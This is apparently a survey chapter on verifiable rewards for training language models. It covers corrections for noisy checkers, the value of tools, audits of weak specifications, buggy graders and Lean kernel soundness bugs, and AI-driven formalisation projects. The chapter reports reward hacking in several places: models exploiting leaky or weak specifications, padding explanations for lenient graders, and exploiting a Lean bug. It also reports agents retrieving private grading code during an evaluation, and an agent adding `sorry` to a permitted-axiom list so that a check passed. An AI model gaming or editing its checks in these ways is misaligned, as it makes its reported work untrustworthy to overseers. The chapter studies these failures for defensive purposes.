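With t = 90% and f = 20%, an accepted attempt now gets a reward of 1.14 and a rejected one gets −0.29. On average, a correct attempt gets 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29 = 1 and a wrong one gets 0, as with a perfect checker. GRPO's normalisation would undo this correction, since it cancels any shift or positive rescaling of the rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore also replace the standard deviation with an estimate of what it would be without checker errors, or use Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide by the standard deviation.

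Tests of the method used learned reward models as the checkers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, one reward model accepted 2% of wrong answers and rejected 39% of correct ones. The correction raised a small Llama model's accuracy from 52.5% to 59.2%. On programming, with a reward model that accepted 53% of wrong programs, the gains were at most 1.5 points.

Part of this gain may come from giving the reward more weight rather than from removing errors. Dr. GRPO subtracts the mean reward, which cancels f, so the correction only multiplies the result by a constant, 1/(t − f), which is about 1.7 for that mathematics checker. A developer could get the same updates by giving the uncorrected reward 1.7 times as much weight against the penalty. In some of El Mansouri and colleagues' tests with simulated errors, the corrected model even beat one trained on perfect rewards. That result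 is easier to explain by a better choice of weight than by the removal of noise.

The correction also needs good estimates. El Mansouri and colleagues' bound implies that estimating t − f to within 20% with 95% confidence takes about 450 labelled examples each of right and wrong answers when t − f is 0.7, but about 22,000 of each when it is 0.1. They made their wrong answers by altering numbers in correct ones or adding bugs to them, so the measured f may differ from the rate on the model's own mistakes.

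Gupta and Joshi describe an alternative by Cai and colleagues that needs only the rate of false rejections. During training, a small model estimates this rate by re-examining about 10% of the rejected attempts. With real checkers, the correction added 1.2 to 2.8 points. It failed when the answer key contained the model's own typical errors, even when it was given the true error rates. According to Gupta and Joshi, nobody has tested either correction against errors that the model can exploit. Rescaling would not help in the example with the trick, because the trick would still earn more than a correct answer.

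### What a tool adds within a token budget

A better checker lowers f, while a tool can raise p. In the opening example with f = 1%, raising p from 1% to 10% increases the chance that an accepted attempt is correct from 50% to 92%.

In *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, Lin and Xu (2025) try to prove that tools let a model solve problems it otherwise could not. They start from an earlier theorem that RLVR cannot raise an answer's probability from zero. Language models give almost every string some tiny probability, so Lin and Xu count only answers whose probability exceeds a threshold ε.

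The first proof uses a random oracle, an idealised function that returns m random bits for each new input and repeats them if the input recurs. A model that can call the oracle gets the bits directly, while a model without it has to guess and is right with probability 2⁻ᵐ. For m = 256 that is about 1 in 10⁷⁷, so some ε separates the two.

The proof shows that the answer is extremely improbable without the tool, though not impossible. It also has a gap where Lin and Xu argue that the model with the tool can still produce every text-only answer by never calling the tool. Those answers keep some probability, but their probability may fall below ε once the model assigns much of the total to tool calls.

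The second argument is closer to practice. Let B be the token budget, which covers the prompt, the model's output and everything the tool returns. A strategy is feasible if the model assigns positive probability to at least one way of carrying it out within B tokens. Checking n cases in prose takes a number of tokens proportional to n, while a Python loop takes roughly the same number for any n. So for any B, there is an n for which only the program fits within the budget.

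In ReTool's four-digit problem, a search downwards from 9999 checks 4,306 numbers before it can stop at 5694. The program for this search takes a few lines, but at 30 tokens per number, doing the search in prose would take about 129,000 tokens, far more than the 16,384 that Lin and Xu allowed per answer.

Several assumptions limit what follows:

- Lin and Xu count strategies, not solved problems. The four-digit problem also has a short solution using remainders on division by 7, so a model without Python loses the search but not necessarily the answer.
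- Positive probability is a weak requirement. A model may be able to write the right program in principle and almost never do so, which fits the finding that ReTool's model gained little from Python before reinforcement learning.
- The budget counts tokens but not running time. A loop over 2¹⁰⁰ cases is short to write and would never finish.
- The theorem as worded has one problem size that works for every budget. The proof supports only a size that depends on the budget.

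Lin and Xu also compared Qwen3-8B, trained with reinforcement learning to use Python, with the text-only model on 512 hard competition problems. With 256 attempts per problem, 15.4% of the problems were solved only by the model with Python, and 1.8% only by the text-only model. The model with Python had a higher Pass@k at every k up to 256, whereas in earlier studies of text-only training the untrained model often caught up with the trained one. This is good evidence that Python did more than improve reliability, although the two models differed in training as well as in tools.

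The advantage was largest on problems that suit a standard algorithm, but it was still about 9 points at 256 attempts on problems that Gemini 2.5 Pro rated as mostly abstract. Lin and Xu found that the model used code to test conjectures as well as to calculate. Some of the gain on abstract problems may also come from finding the answer by search without the insight a proof would need, since the test graded only final answers.

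## Audits of the checkers: weak specifications, faulty graders and kernel bugs

A checker can accept worthless work because the specification is too weak, the code that turns an engine's output into a score has a bug, or the engine itself is faulty. Audits find weak specifications and faulty scoring code far more often than faulty engines. In 2026, however, language models became good at finding bugs in the engines.

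### Specifications that ask for too little

Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write verified programs in Dafny. Each task supplied a formal specification and an empty method to fill in. A program that verified earned full reward, and one that only compiled earned partial reward. The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581 in 430 training steps.

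Tan then read the model's attempts at five held-out tasks. The programs had become short and changed little from one checkpoint to the next. The specification for one task, about packing cowbells, required only that the result be at least zero, and the model returned zero. Another task was to find the remaining area of a farm. Its specification included a function that computed the answer, so the model called that function.

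The cowbell program does not solve the packing problem, so training against its weak specification rewards a wrong program. The farm program is correct, but its leaky specification mostly wastes training because the formula is the whole solution and writing it gives the model no practice in finding an algorithm.

Five tasks are too few to show how common either fault was, but the filtering that followed gives a rough idea. Claude Opus 4.5 rated 2,334 Dafny tasks from 0 to 3 on difficulty, on faithfulness to the original problem and on how much of the solution the specification gave away. Tan kept 1,149, allowing slight leakage. Of the tasks derived from APPS, the collection used in the first run, only 29% passed, compared with 58% of the others. Some tasks were rejected only because they were too easy, so the rejection rates overstate the share with faulty specifications.

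A second run on the filtered tasks reached a held-out reward of only 0.247, then fell to 0.097. Tan concludes that the reward became harder to earn and more closely tied to real skill. That is likely, but the second run also drew on more sources and required a different answer format, so the lower score reflects harder tasks as well as lost shortcuts. Scoring the first model on the filtered tasks would help separate these two effects.

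Tan next trained a 30-billion-parameter model that could make up to four attempts at each task and read Dafny's errors between them. The model lost 0.5 points if it changed the specification or bypassed verification. The share of held-out tasks it completed rose from 5.4% to 31.1%. The thesis's abstract gives the starting figure as 9.7%, but that is the smaller model's final reward with one attempt.

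A developer can test specifications instead of asking a language model to rate them. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *SpecRL* for the reverse task, in which the model receives a finished Dafny program and writes its specification. Verification alone is a poor reward because a specification that permits any result holds for every program. The team therefore ran each program on sample inputs and replaced the outputs with wrong ones, which a precise specification should reject.

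Suppose a program should return the largest element of a list, or −1 if the list is empty. For the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, the correct output is 5. The tests pair this list with the wrong outputs 14, 100 and 3, and the empty list with the wrong output 99. A specification that covers only nonempty lists and requires the result to be at least as large as every element rejects only the 3. If it also requires the result to be in the list, it rejects 14 and 100 as well, but it still permits 99 because it doesn't cover the empty list.

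SpecRL gives 0.05 points for readable Dafny code, another 0.15 if the code compiles, another 0.30 if it verifies, and up to another 0.50 for the share of wrong outputs the specification rejects. The two specifications above would earn 0.625 and 0.875. An empty specification would earn 0.50, while a serious attempt that failed to verify would earn 0.20, so SpecRL gives zero to trivial specifications. It also gives zero to answers that alter the program or assume what they should prove, a check similar to Ma and colleagues' integrity audit.

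After reinforcement learning, a 7-billion-parameter model's specifications for 232 longer programs rejected 24.3% of wrong outputs on the first try, up from 18.2% before. The share of specifications that verified rose from about 5.4% to 10.4%. Training with a different reward, which gave full marks to any specification at least as strong as the dataset's own, produced specifications that rejected 17.6% of wrong outputs.

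Experiments with a smaller model showed that both main parts of the reward were needed. Without the wrong-output tests, the share rejected fell from 22.2% to 19.1%. Without the points for verification, it rose to 29.4%, but fewer specifications passed verification than before training. Huang and colleagues did not test the zero-reward rule separately. Their method also compares the specification with the program, not with the programmer's intention, so if the program has a bug, the specification that scores best describes the buggy behavior.

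Lean provers have benefited from faulty specifications too. Rute and Zhu (2025) discuss benchmark problems that introduced contradictory axioms, from which a model can prove anything. They also describe a wrongly formalised MiniF2F problem. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 exploited the error, while Kimina-Prover failed to solve the problem.

### Graders with bugs

Fuzzing is a way of testing software by feeding it many awkward inputs. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, used it to test graders, the programs that score attempts. Ray wrote deliberately faulty graders for arithmetic answers, tool calls in JSON and short Python functions, along with a stricter version of each. The faulty graders accepted 83%, 87% and 56% of the wrong answers, and the strict ones accepted none. These rates do not show how often real graders fail, because Ray chose both the bugs and the answers that trigger them.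 The effect of successive repairs is more informative:

| Grader | False accept rate after each repair |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 83% at first; 23% with a marked final answer required; still 23% with contradictory answers rejected; 0% with a tighter numerical tolerance |
| Tool calls | 87% at first; 75% with the tool's name checked; 37% with argument values checked; 25% with extra fields rejected; 12% with duplicate fields rejected; 0% with no text allowed around the JSON |
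| Code | 55% at first; 26% when printed text no longer counts as a result; 0% with hidden tests |

These figures depend on the order of the repairs. Rejecting contradictory answers had no effect once the grader required a marked final answer, but it might have helped if it had been applied first.

Ray also tested existing software. The mathematics checker math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. In all ten, the correct value appeared somewhere in the text but not as a marked final answer, so whether this is a bug depends on what the developer counts as an answer. A stricter checker built on SymPy accepted none of the 60 wrong answers and all 40 correct ones, though it failed to parse 24 of the 100 responses, compared with 10 for math-verify. Another tool, jsonschema, accepted no wrong tool calls, but only because it could not parse any of them. A low false accept rate is therefore hard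 to interpret without knowing what share of answers the grader could parse.

Ray's training experiments used a search program, not a language model. The program modified ready-made answers and kept those that scored well. With the faulty mathematics grader, its average reward reached 0.97, although only 15% of its answers satisfied the strict grader. The experiment shows that reward feedback can concentrate attempts on a loophole, but a language model would first have to produce an answer that uses the loophole.

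In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-4B on a task that a program could score exactly. Access rules allowed or blocked an AI agent's request according to ten features, such as the tool, the target domain and the user's role. The model had to give the decision and name the features responsible. There are only 124,416 combinations of features, so a program can calculate which features determine each decision.

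Suppose three features determine a decision, and the model lists those three and five others. Its recall is 1 because it listed every feature needed, and its precision is 3/8. The exact checker combines the two into a score of 2 × 1 × 0.375/1.375, or about 0.55. A checker that only tests whether the listed features are sufficient gives the same answer full marks.

The team degraded the exact checker in seven ways and trained a copy of the model with each version, while the exact checker scored every attempt in the background. Before this training the model's true score was 0.731. Four of the rewards gave these results after 150 steps:

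| What the reward measured | Score from the training checker | True score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact quality of the explanation | Same as true score | 0.871 |
| Whether the named features were sufficient | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| Whether the model named the needed features, with no penalty for extras | 0.974 | 0.692 |
| Only whether the decision was correct | 1.000 | 0.714 |

The figure for the exact reward is an average of two runs. In the second and third rows, the model learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant features. In the last row, almost every attempt reached the right decision, so 137 of the 150 steps gave no training signal. Random errors in reading the model's answer slowed learning. Treating similar features as interchangeable and using a language model as judge each did little harm.

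Arunkumar and colleagues predicted these outcomes partly from an audit before training. They gave each checker pairs of explanations of known quality and counted how often it ranked the worse one higher. The error rate was 50.4% for the checker that looked only at the decision, no better than chance, and 20.8% for the sufficiency checker. Yet the sufficiency checker did somewhat more damage, because a model learns to pad its explanations when the checker rewards padding but learns nothing about them when all explanations get the same score. The audit therefore also measures whether a checker tends to score too high or too low, and a short trial run shows how often all the scores are the same.

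The sufficiency checker reduced the true score in all ten repetitions, seven times by more than two standard errors, but the loss varied widely in size. The method also needs explanations whose true quality is known, which developers can construct exactly for access rules but not for most tasks. Egashira and colleagues found that error rates alone did not predict the outcome of training. This audit improves on error rates by examining what kind of answer the checker tends to reward.

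Faulty graders are also common outside such experiments. Arunkumar and colleagues cite a finding by Rajan that 28.5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software issues, accept an incorrect fix. Capable agents may also look for the grader. According to OpenAI, agents under evaluation retrieved private grading code from the company's research computers in July 2026. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the evaluation group METR (2026) judged that agents in the wider incident mainly sought to learn how the evaluation was scored.

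### Theorems that never reached the kernel

In 2025, DeepSeek reported that its prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B had learned to exploit a bug in Lean 4.9.0. Under certain conditions, Lean failed to report that a proof using an ordinary search tactic was incomplete. The file compiled without an error even though the theorem never reached the kernel. The kernel was working correctly, but the training program took successful compilation to mean that the kernel had accepted the theorem.

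In *A better Lean checker*, Rute (2025) points out that lean4checker, the obvious remedy, would not have been enough. The program sends compiled proofs through the kernel again, but it does not check that the file contains the expected theorem. A submission can also redefine a familiar symbol, such as the plus sign, before it states the theorem. The proof is then valid and the axiom listing shows no problem, but the theorem does not mean what it appears to mean.

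The bug probably had little effect on DeepSeek's published MiniF2F score. Rute (2025) expected a change of about one problem, but was more concerned about PutnamBench, for which DeepSeek had not yet released its proofs. A later audit supports that concern. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, ran three provers on PutnamBench and listed the axioms behind every proof that compiled. DeepSeek's prover had produced proofs with hidden gaps:

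| Attempts per problem | False proofs from separate attempts | False proofs from tree search |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4 | 11 |
| 128 | 8 | 19 |

With the same tree search and 32 attempts, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B solved only 26 of the 659 problems, so eleven false successes would badly distort a comparison. Vamshi and Yang do not claim that tree search causes the problem. Their results show that fixing Lean does not change a model that has already learned the habit, so anyone who runs the 2025 model still needs to check its proofs for gaps.

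*ProofGate* (Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu) checked all 635 published MiniF2F proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover-72B and found no missing steps. Eleven of Kimina's proofs rely on the result of compiled code, so they depend on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. The audit also found that the files released as Goedel-Prover-V2's MiniF2F proofs contained only the problem statements, with `sorry` in place of the proofs.

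An AI agent can get a proof past an axiom check by changing the check. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a project in which an agent was repairing a proof that had failed this kind of check. The agent added `sorry` to the list of permitted axioms, and the check passed. An audit found the change fourteen minutes later, and the team restored the list and proved the missing lemma. This was the only such case recorded during the project.

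### Bugs in the kernel

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. According to the conjecture, every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. The disproof was wrong, but Lean's kernel accepted it, as did nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust by Chris Bailey.

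Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explained the error in a postmortem, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False, a statement that has no valid proof. Any statement follows from False, so a kernel that accepts such a proof can be made to accept anything. Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour of the report.

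The bug was in how the kernel handled definitions of new data types. Such a definition can place the new type inside an existing one, as when a tree contains a list of smaller trees. The kernel then generates a helper type. If the existing type had a parameter that none of its components used, the helper type omitted that parameter, and the kernel never checked the expression supplied for it. An invalid expression there could lead to a proof of False. Lean's ordinary front end would have caught the expression, so the exploit had to send the definition directly to the kernel.

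Nanoda did check this part of the definition, but it had an unrelated bug. The disproof used both bugs by placing an expression that nanoda wrongly accepted where Lean's kernel never inspected it. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and it was fixed a week before the report on Lean's kernel, so the disproof passed only out-of-date versions of nanoda. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, suggested instead that models had recently become strong enough to find such bugs.

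A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official one because its code for handling these definitions was ported from the official kernel. A second implementation is useful only where its developers worked independently.

Other discoveries that summer fit Breitner's explanation. With help from GPT-5.6 Sol, Patrick Hulin found a kernel bug that was fixed on July 22 (Lean 2026). In August, OpenAI's Daniel Selsam used the company's internal models to find another. The kernel stored which expressions it had found equal, and combined those results in a way that made later answers depend on the order of the checks. An OpenAI agent used this bug to construct two proofs of False, both of which nanoda rejects, according to Lean (2026).

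The same release fixed an error in how the kernel decided whether an expression was a proposition. Nanoda also accepted the resulting false proof, but the developers believe lean4lean does not have this bug. Nanoda and lean4lean have therefore each caught an error that the other shared with the official kernel.

A fault outside the kernel can look much like a kernel fault to a user. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, September 2026) described a false proof that exploited a bug in Lean's handling of strings. Trail of Bits, a security company, found the bug while using GPT-5.6 to review code. Lean's editor marked the theorem as proved, but listing its axioms reveals the problem.

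Proof assistants other than Lean have had such bugs too. AI-assisted searches in 2026 found seven proofs of False in Rocq, and Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

### What SafeVerify, Comparator and second kernels catch

SafeVerify, documented on Lean's package index, Reservoir, compares two compiled files: a target containing theorem statements with gaps in place of proofs, and a submission that must prove the same statements. It rechecks the submission with Lean's kernel, confirms that the statements match and allows only the three standard axioms, so a model can't pass by leaving out the theorem or redefining its symbols. Compilation can run arbitrary code, so the documentation recommends compiling the files in a sandbox before running SafeVerify.

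Lean's *Comparator*, which DeepSeek used to evaluate V4, makes the same comparisons but relies less on the submission being trustworthy. According to its documentation, Comparator exports the compiled submission to a separate format before checking it, and compares every definition that the theorem statement uses. Users can also have nanoda check the export.

SafeVerify loads compiled Lean files directly into memory, where a malformed object can cause kernel errors. Hanson (2026, *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit*) used this weakness to make a false proof that passed lean4checker and SafeVerify. The proof failed in Comparator because the export step did not preserve the malformed object. SafeVerify's developer posted a fix in under six hours.

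The table combines the developers' reports with what follows from the design of the tools. It shows whether each would have caught the error before the relevant bug was fixed:

| Failure | SafeVerify | Comparator with Lean's kernel alone | Comparator with nanoda added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem never reached the kernel (2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Malformed object (January 2026) | No | Yes | Yes |
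| Kernel bug found by Hulin (July 2026) | Not reported | Yes | Yes |
| Kernel bug behind the Collatz disproof (July 2026) | No | No | Yes, with an up-to-date nanoda |
| Kernel's stored conclusions about equality (August 2026) | Probably not | Probably not | Yes |
| Kernel's test for propositions (August 2026) | No | No | No |

None of these tools can check whether the target statement is the right one. Comparator has another gap when the model must supply part of the statement, such as the answer to an open question. The model could define the "answer" as the question itself and prove the two equivalent. Lean's documentation therefore recommends an additional check for such tasks, possibly by a person.

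### Certificates for solver answers

SAT/SMT solvers have no small kernel of this kind, but some of their answers come with evidence that another program can check. When a solver returns `sat`, it can supply values for the unknowns, and a checker only has to substitute them into the formula. An `unsat` answer is harder to check because it means that no solution exists.

For `unsat`, a SAT solver can write a certificate, a list of small deductions that end in a contradiction. Take four conditions on two true-or-false unknowns:

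(a ∨ b), (a ∨ ¬b), (¬a ∨ b) and (¬a ∨ ¬b).

The certificate might first claim that a is true. To check this, the checker supposes that a is false. The first condition then requires b to be true and the second requires it to be false, so a must be true. With a true, the last two conditions contradict each other in the same way. This establishes `unsat` without any searching by the checker. Real certificates can be enormous, but each step is this simple, so the checker can be a short program that people have proved correct.

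SAT solvers have standard formats for these certificates. SMT certificates are less standardized because they must also justify steps in arithmetic and other theories, and any earlier simplification of the formula. Solvers such as Z3 and cvc5 can produce proofs for many problems, but they use different formats and do not cover every feature equally well. Dafny normally accepts its solver's answer without checking a certificate.

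Lean's `bv_decide` tactic combines a proof assistant with a SAT solver. It translates a claim about fixed-width binary numbers, such as the 64-bit version of "n² + n is even", into a SAT problem. An outside solver searches for a counterexample, and a checker proved correct in Lean examines the solver's certificate that none exists. The checker runs as compiled code for speed. The Lean Language Reference describes this use as generally trustworthy, but it makes the proof depend on Lean's compiler, and Comparator cannot check the proof.

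A certificate protects against a bug in the solver, but not against translation errors like those in the tool-use experiments.

### Training rewards and published theorems

No audit has measured all these failures on the same work, but their frequencies seem to differ greatly. About half of Tan's tasks failed a filter for weak, leaky or easy specifications, and more than a quarter of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified accepted a wrong fix. By contrast, the 635 proofs in ProofGate had no missing steps. Rute (2025) wrote in December that AI had rarely exploited Lean's quirks so far. Deliberate searches or unusual constructions exposed the kernel bugs of 2026, and none of the accounts describes a model finding one during training.

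How often a failure occurs early in training is a poor guide to the harm it can do. As the earlier theory showed, a trick that works in one attempt in a thousand can become the dominant strategy if it earns more reward than correct work. DeepSeek's prover found its bug through an ordinary tactic that any Lean prover might try, whereas the Collatz bug required a program that communicated directly with the kernel. A developer can make the second kind of exploit much less likely by allowing only ordinary proof steps in submissions, and can use the saved effort to improve the specifications.

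Checks also differ in speed. A training run may need millions of them, and Bailey, in the discussion that Rute started, argued that a full replay of large projects is unsuitable for a training loop. According to Axiom Math's documentation, its *comparator* service is slower and more thorough than its ordinary proof check. Mistral used a workable compromise to train Leanstral, in which the compiler gave feedback during an attempt and SafeVerify judged the result. A developer could also run Comparator with a second kernel on a sample of accepted proofs throughout training, to catch a new exploit before the model learns to rely on it.

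A published theorem needs only one verdict, so several kernels and human readers can check it. An error is also more serious, because a single false acceptance invalidates the result. The false Collatz disproof was caught after three days, partly because such a claim attracts attention. A false lemma deep in a large AI-written library would attract far less, so routine checks with several up-to-date kernels matter more there.

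## Observed use in large mathematical projects

Frontier developers disclose little about whether provers help train their models, but in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic described how their models used engines in three large mathematical projects. These accounts can show when an engine was used but not how much it contributed, because neither company reports repeating a project without it. Neither company disclosed how it trained the models, so a model that didn't use Lean during a search may still have gained some of its skill from training with rewards based on Lean.

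### The Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can develop a singularity, where the speed grows without bound in a finite time. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof that it can. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and produces a vortex that shrinks, stretches and speeds up while the total energy stays finite.

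OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the search, which used agents running on an internal model that was still in training. The agents could run code and read a cached copy of the internet. Some groups tried to prove that flows always stay smooth, while others tried to prove that they can break down. Nearly 100 agents first took about 50 hours to solve a related problem about fluids without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this solution. It also used Codex, its coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once and found the argument 88 hours after the first agents started.

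By its own account, OpenAI used Lean only after that. GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model than the one that had searched for the proof, took another 17 hours to formalise and check it. OpenAI's choice of the less capable model suggests that finding the argument was harder than putting it into Lean. DeepSeek-V4's Putnam pipeline also produced solutions in prose before proofs in Lean.

The order is uncertain, because an agent that can run code may also be able to run Lean, and OpenAI doesn't report which programs the agents ran. Ordinary code is useful in a search because it can quickly refute a guess by calculating a counterexample, whereas a failed Lean proof doesn't show that the guess is false.

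However, code may not have been central to this proof. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the agents relied heavily on the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa's strategy of combining infinitely many well-behaved solutions into one that breaks down. This strategy needs no computer, unlike the more common approach of simulating a breakdown and then bounding the numerical errors. The agents could still have used code to test ideas.

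The prover is more clearly useful as a final check. While working on Navier–Stokes, the agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, far more than anyone could read. A Lean proof lets mathematicians ignore this output and examine the formal statement, which Quanta Magazine says people still have to check.

A rival project used Lean in a similar way. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had a Lean-verified proof of a related result about fluids without viscosity by August 22. Buckmaster called the first version a language model wrote "the most horrendous I have ever read". Lean could verify the result before the two had a readable account of it.

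### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, after spending a year repairing a gap that a reviewer had found. Anthropic therefore started from a known argument and had to write it in enough detail for Lean, including a great deal of background mathematics that Mathlib lacked.

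Dozens of agents running on an internal version of Claude, Anthropic's language model, formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean between August 7 and August 17, 2026. They wrote 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Mathlib, using about six billion output tokens. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people sometimes set priorities but wrote no mathematics and only one line of Lean, which stated the goal. The agents built on earlier human work, including Mathlib and 106 files adapted from two other projects.

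The first attempts failed. The agents made some early progress, then lost track of what the project had already established and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab, the Columbia University group whose members built the software used in the successful run, reports that the agents also duplicated each other's work. Excluding boilerplate, these attempts supplied only about 7% of the final proof's lines.

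*Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why it doesn't scale to divide a large project by writing an outline with `sorry` in each gap and having agents fill the gaps in shared files. A change to one file can force Lean to recompile everything that depends on it, and agents that edit the same files interfere with each other.

The Prove2Me platform stores each theorem's statement separately from its proof and doesn't allow the statement to change after publication. An agent can prove a theorem from other statements that nobody has proved yet, and those statements become the theorem's children in a shared tree.

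To prove the earlier theorem that n² + n is even, an agent could post the child statement "the product of two consecutive integers is even" and prove the theorem from it. Lean can check this step immediately. Once another agent proves the child, the platform marks the theorem as proved. If someone later replaces the child's proof with a shorter one, the theorem doesn't need to be checked again, because the theorem's proof uses only the child's statement.

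Lean's results guided the agents' work throughout the Fermat run. Each accepted proof removed a statement from the list of open ones, and the agents used the tree to choose what to attempt next. On the tenth day, for example, Lean accepted a 7,300-line proof on its first submission, completing in just over two hours a step that another agent had expected to take weeks.

Lean helped much less with choosing statements. An agent trying to prove a false statement sees only failed proofs, which look the same as failed proofs of a hard but true one. Other agents therefore usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma based on an argument, but another found a counterexample by calculating a case the first had skipped. On the ninth day, the agents found and corrected a false statement, then finished that whole branch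 of the proof less than three hours later. Anthropic doesn't report how much time the agents spent on false statements that review missed.

The checking wasn't finished when Prove2Me marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved. Prove2Me had checked each proof only against the statements of its children, so it could have missed a fault in how the proofs fitted together. For instance, if two theorems each relied on the other, both proofs could pass although neither theorem had been established. One agent told colleagues that the honest description was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check".

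Anthropic's team recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform, then built them as a single Lean project, which rules out circular proofs. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Comparator confirmed the theorem's statement and replayed the proof through Lean's kernel, and nanoda, an independent kernel, also accepted it.

The low fidelity rates in the autoformalisation experiments matter less here because the final statement uses only basic arithmetic, and the build also derives Mathlib's own version of the theorem from it. A strange definition partway through the proof can make a lemma useless, but it can't weaken the conclusion.

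Such definitions matter to anyone who wants to reuse the lemmas. The project is a poor library, although it certifies one theorem very well. In an assessment published by Anthropic, Claude notes that the project proves several famous theorems only in the special cases it needs. About two in five theorem statements inside the proof files are word-for-word repeats. When the team moved to a newer version of Lean and Mathlib, 26% of the proof files changed. A clean build takes almost six hours on a machine with 96 processor cores.

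The failed attempts are the closest any of the three projects comes to a comparison. They suggest that access to Lean wasn't enough and that the successful run depended on the shared tree. But Anthropic doesn't report whether the model and the rest of the software stayed the same, and the agents in the successful run could also reuse some of the earlier work. In a much smaller project since then, agents on three personal Claude subscriptions used the platform to formalise Vinogradov's theorem, that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes, in three days.

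### OpenAI's 722 papers

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by an internal model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the papers form 372 groups of results and that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, an average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

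OpenAI supplied Lean code for many of the proofs and promised more. It warned in its notes on the release that results without formal proofs might contain errors (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*).

Published counts of the papers with Lean code differ, partly because the collection grew. On October 8, Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) counted 162 of the 722 manuscripts, or 22%, as verified in Lean. On November 12, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by Kevin Buzzard, put the share with some Lean code at around 45%, which would be about 325 papers. The post also refers to 290 theorems with Lean code, so its two figures may count different things. A paper with some Lean code also isn't necessarily verified.

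Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who leads a separate project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, wrote the post to explain what "checked in Lean" means. He proposed four questions for any such claim:

1. Does the formal statement match the statement in ordinary language?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Is the proof valid, or does it depend on a bug in Lean's kernel?

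For the first question, he gave a short piece of Lean code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. The code compiles, but the statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a = b = c = 0 with n = 3 is a counterexample.

Anyone who tried to prove the theorem would discover this mistake, because a false statement has no valid proof. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous. For example, if the code had correctly excluded zero but also required n to be a multiple of 4, the statement would be true and much easier to prove than the full theorem, and the kernel would accept a proof of it.

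Similarly, about 38 of the 290 theorems (13%) in OpenAI's release came with Lean code that does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise. Buzzard's impression is that the company published while some formalisations were incomplete. A reader who saw only that one of these papers came with Lean code could easily have assumed, wrongly, that Lean had checked the main result.

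The first question can take a lot of work to answer when Mathlib lacks the necessary definitions. Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Stating it takes about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them carefully. He considers the existence of a proof the best evidence that the definitions are right. A proof is evidence that the definitions don't leave out a group that belongs on the list, because such an omission would make the theorem false. But the theorem could still be provable if a definition let in too much.

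Prove2Me offers some help with such statements. A second model sees only the Lean code and writes out in ordinary mathematics exactly what the code states, and a person compares this with the source. The person doesn't have to read Lean but must trust the second model's translation.

The second question can also be hard to answer for a large project. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's Fermat proof, his computer ran out of memory. He declined to vouch for the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 500 gigabytes of memory.

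By November 12, three of OpenAI's papers had been retracted because of a sign error, and none had Lean code. This is consistent with formal proof preventing such errors, but three papers that share one error are too few to estimate how much safer the formalised papers are. Buzzard stressed that nobody had yet asked all four questions about many of the formalised papers, though he had no reason to expect them to fail.

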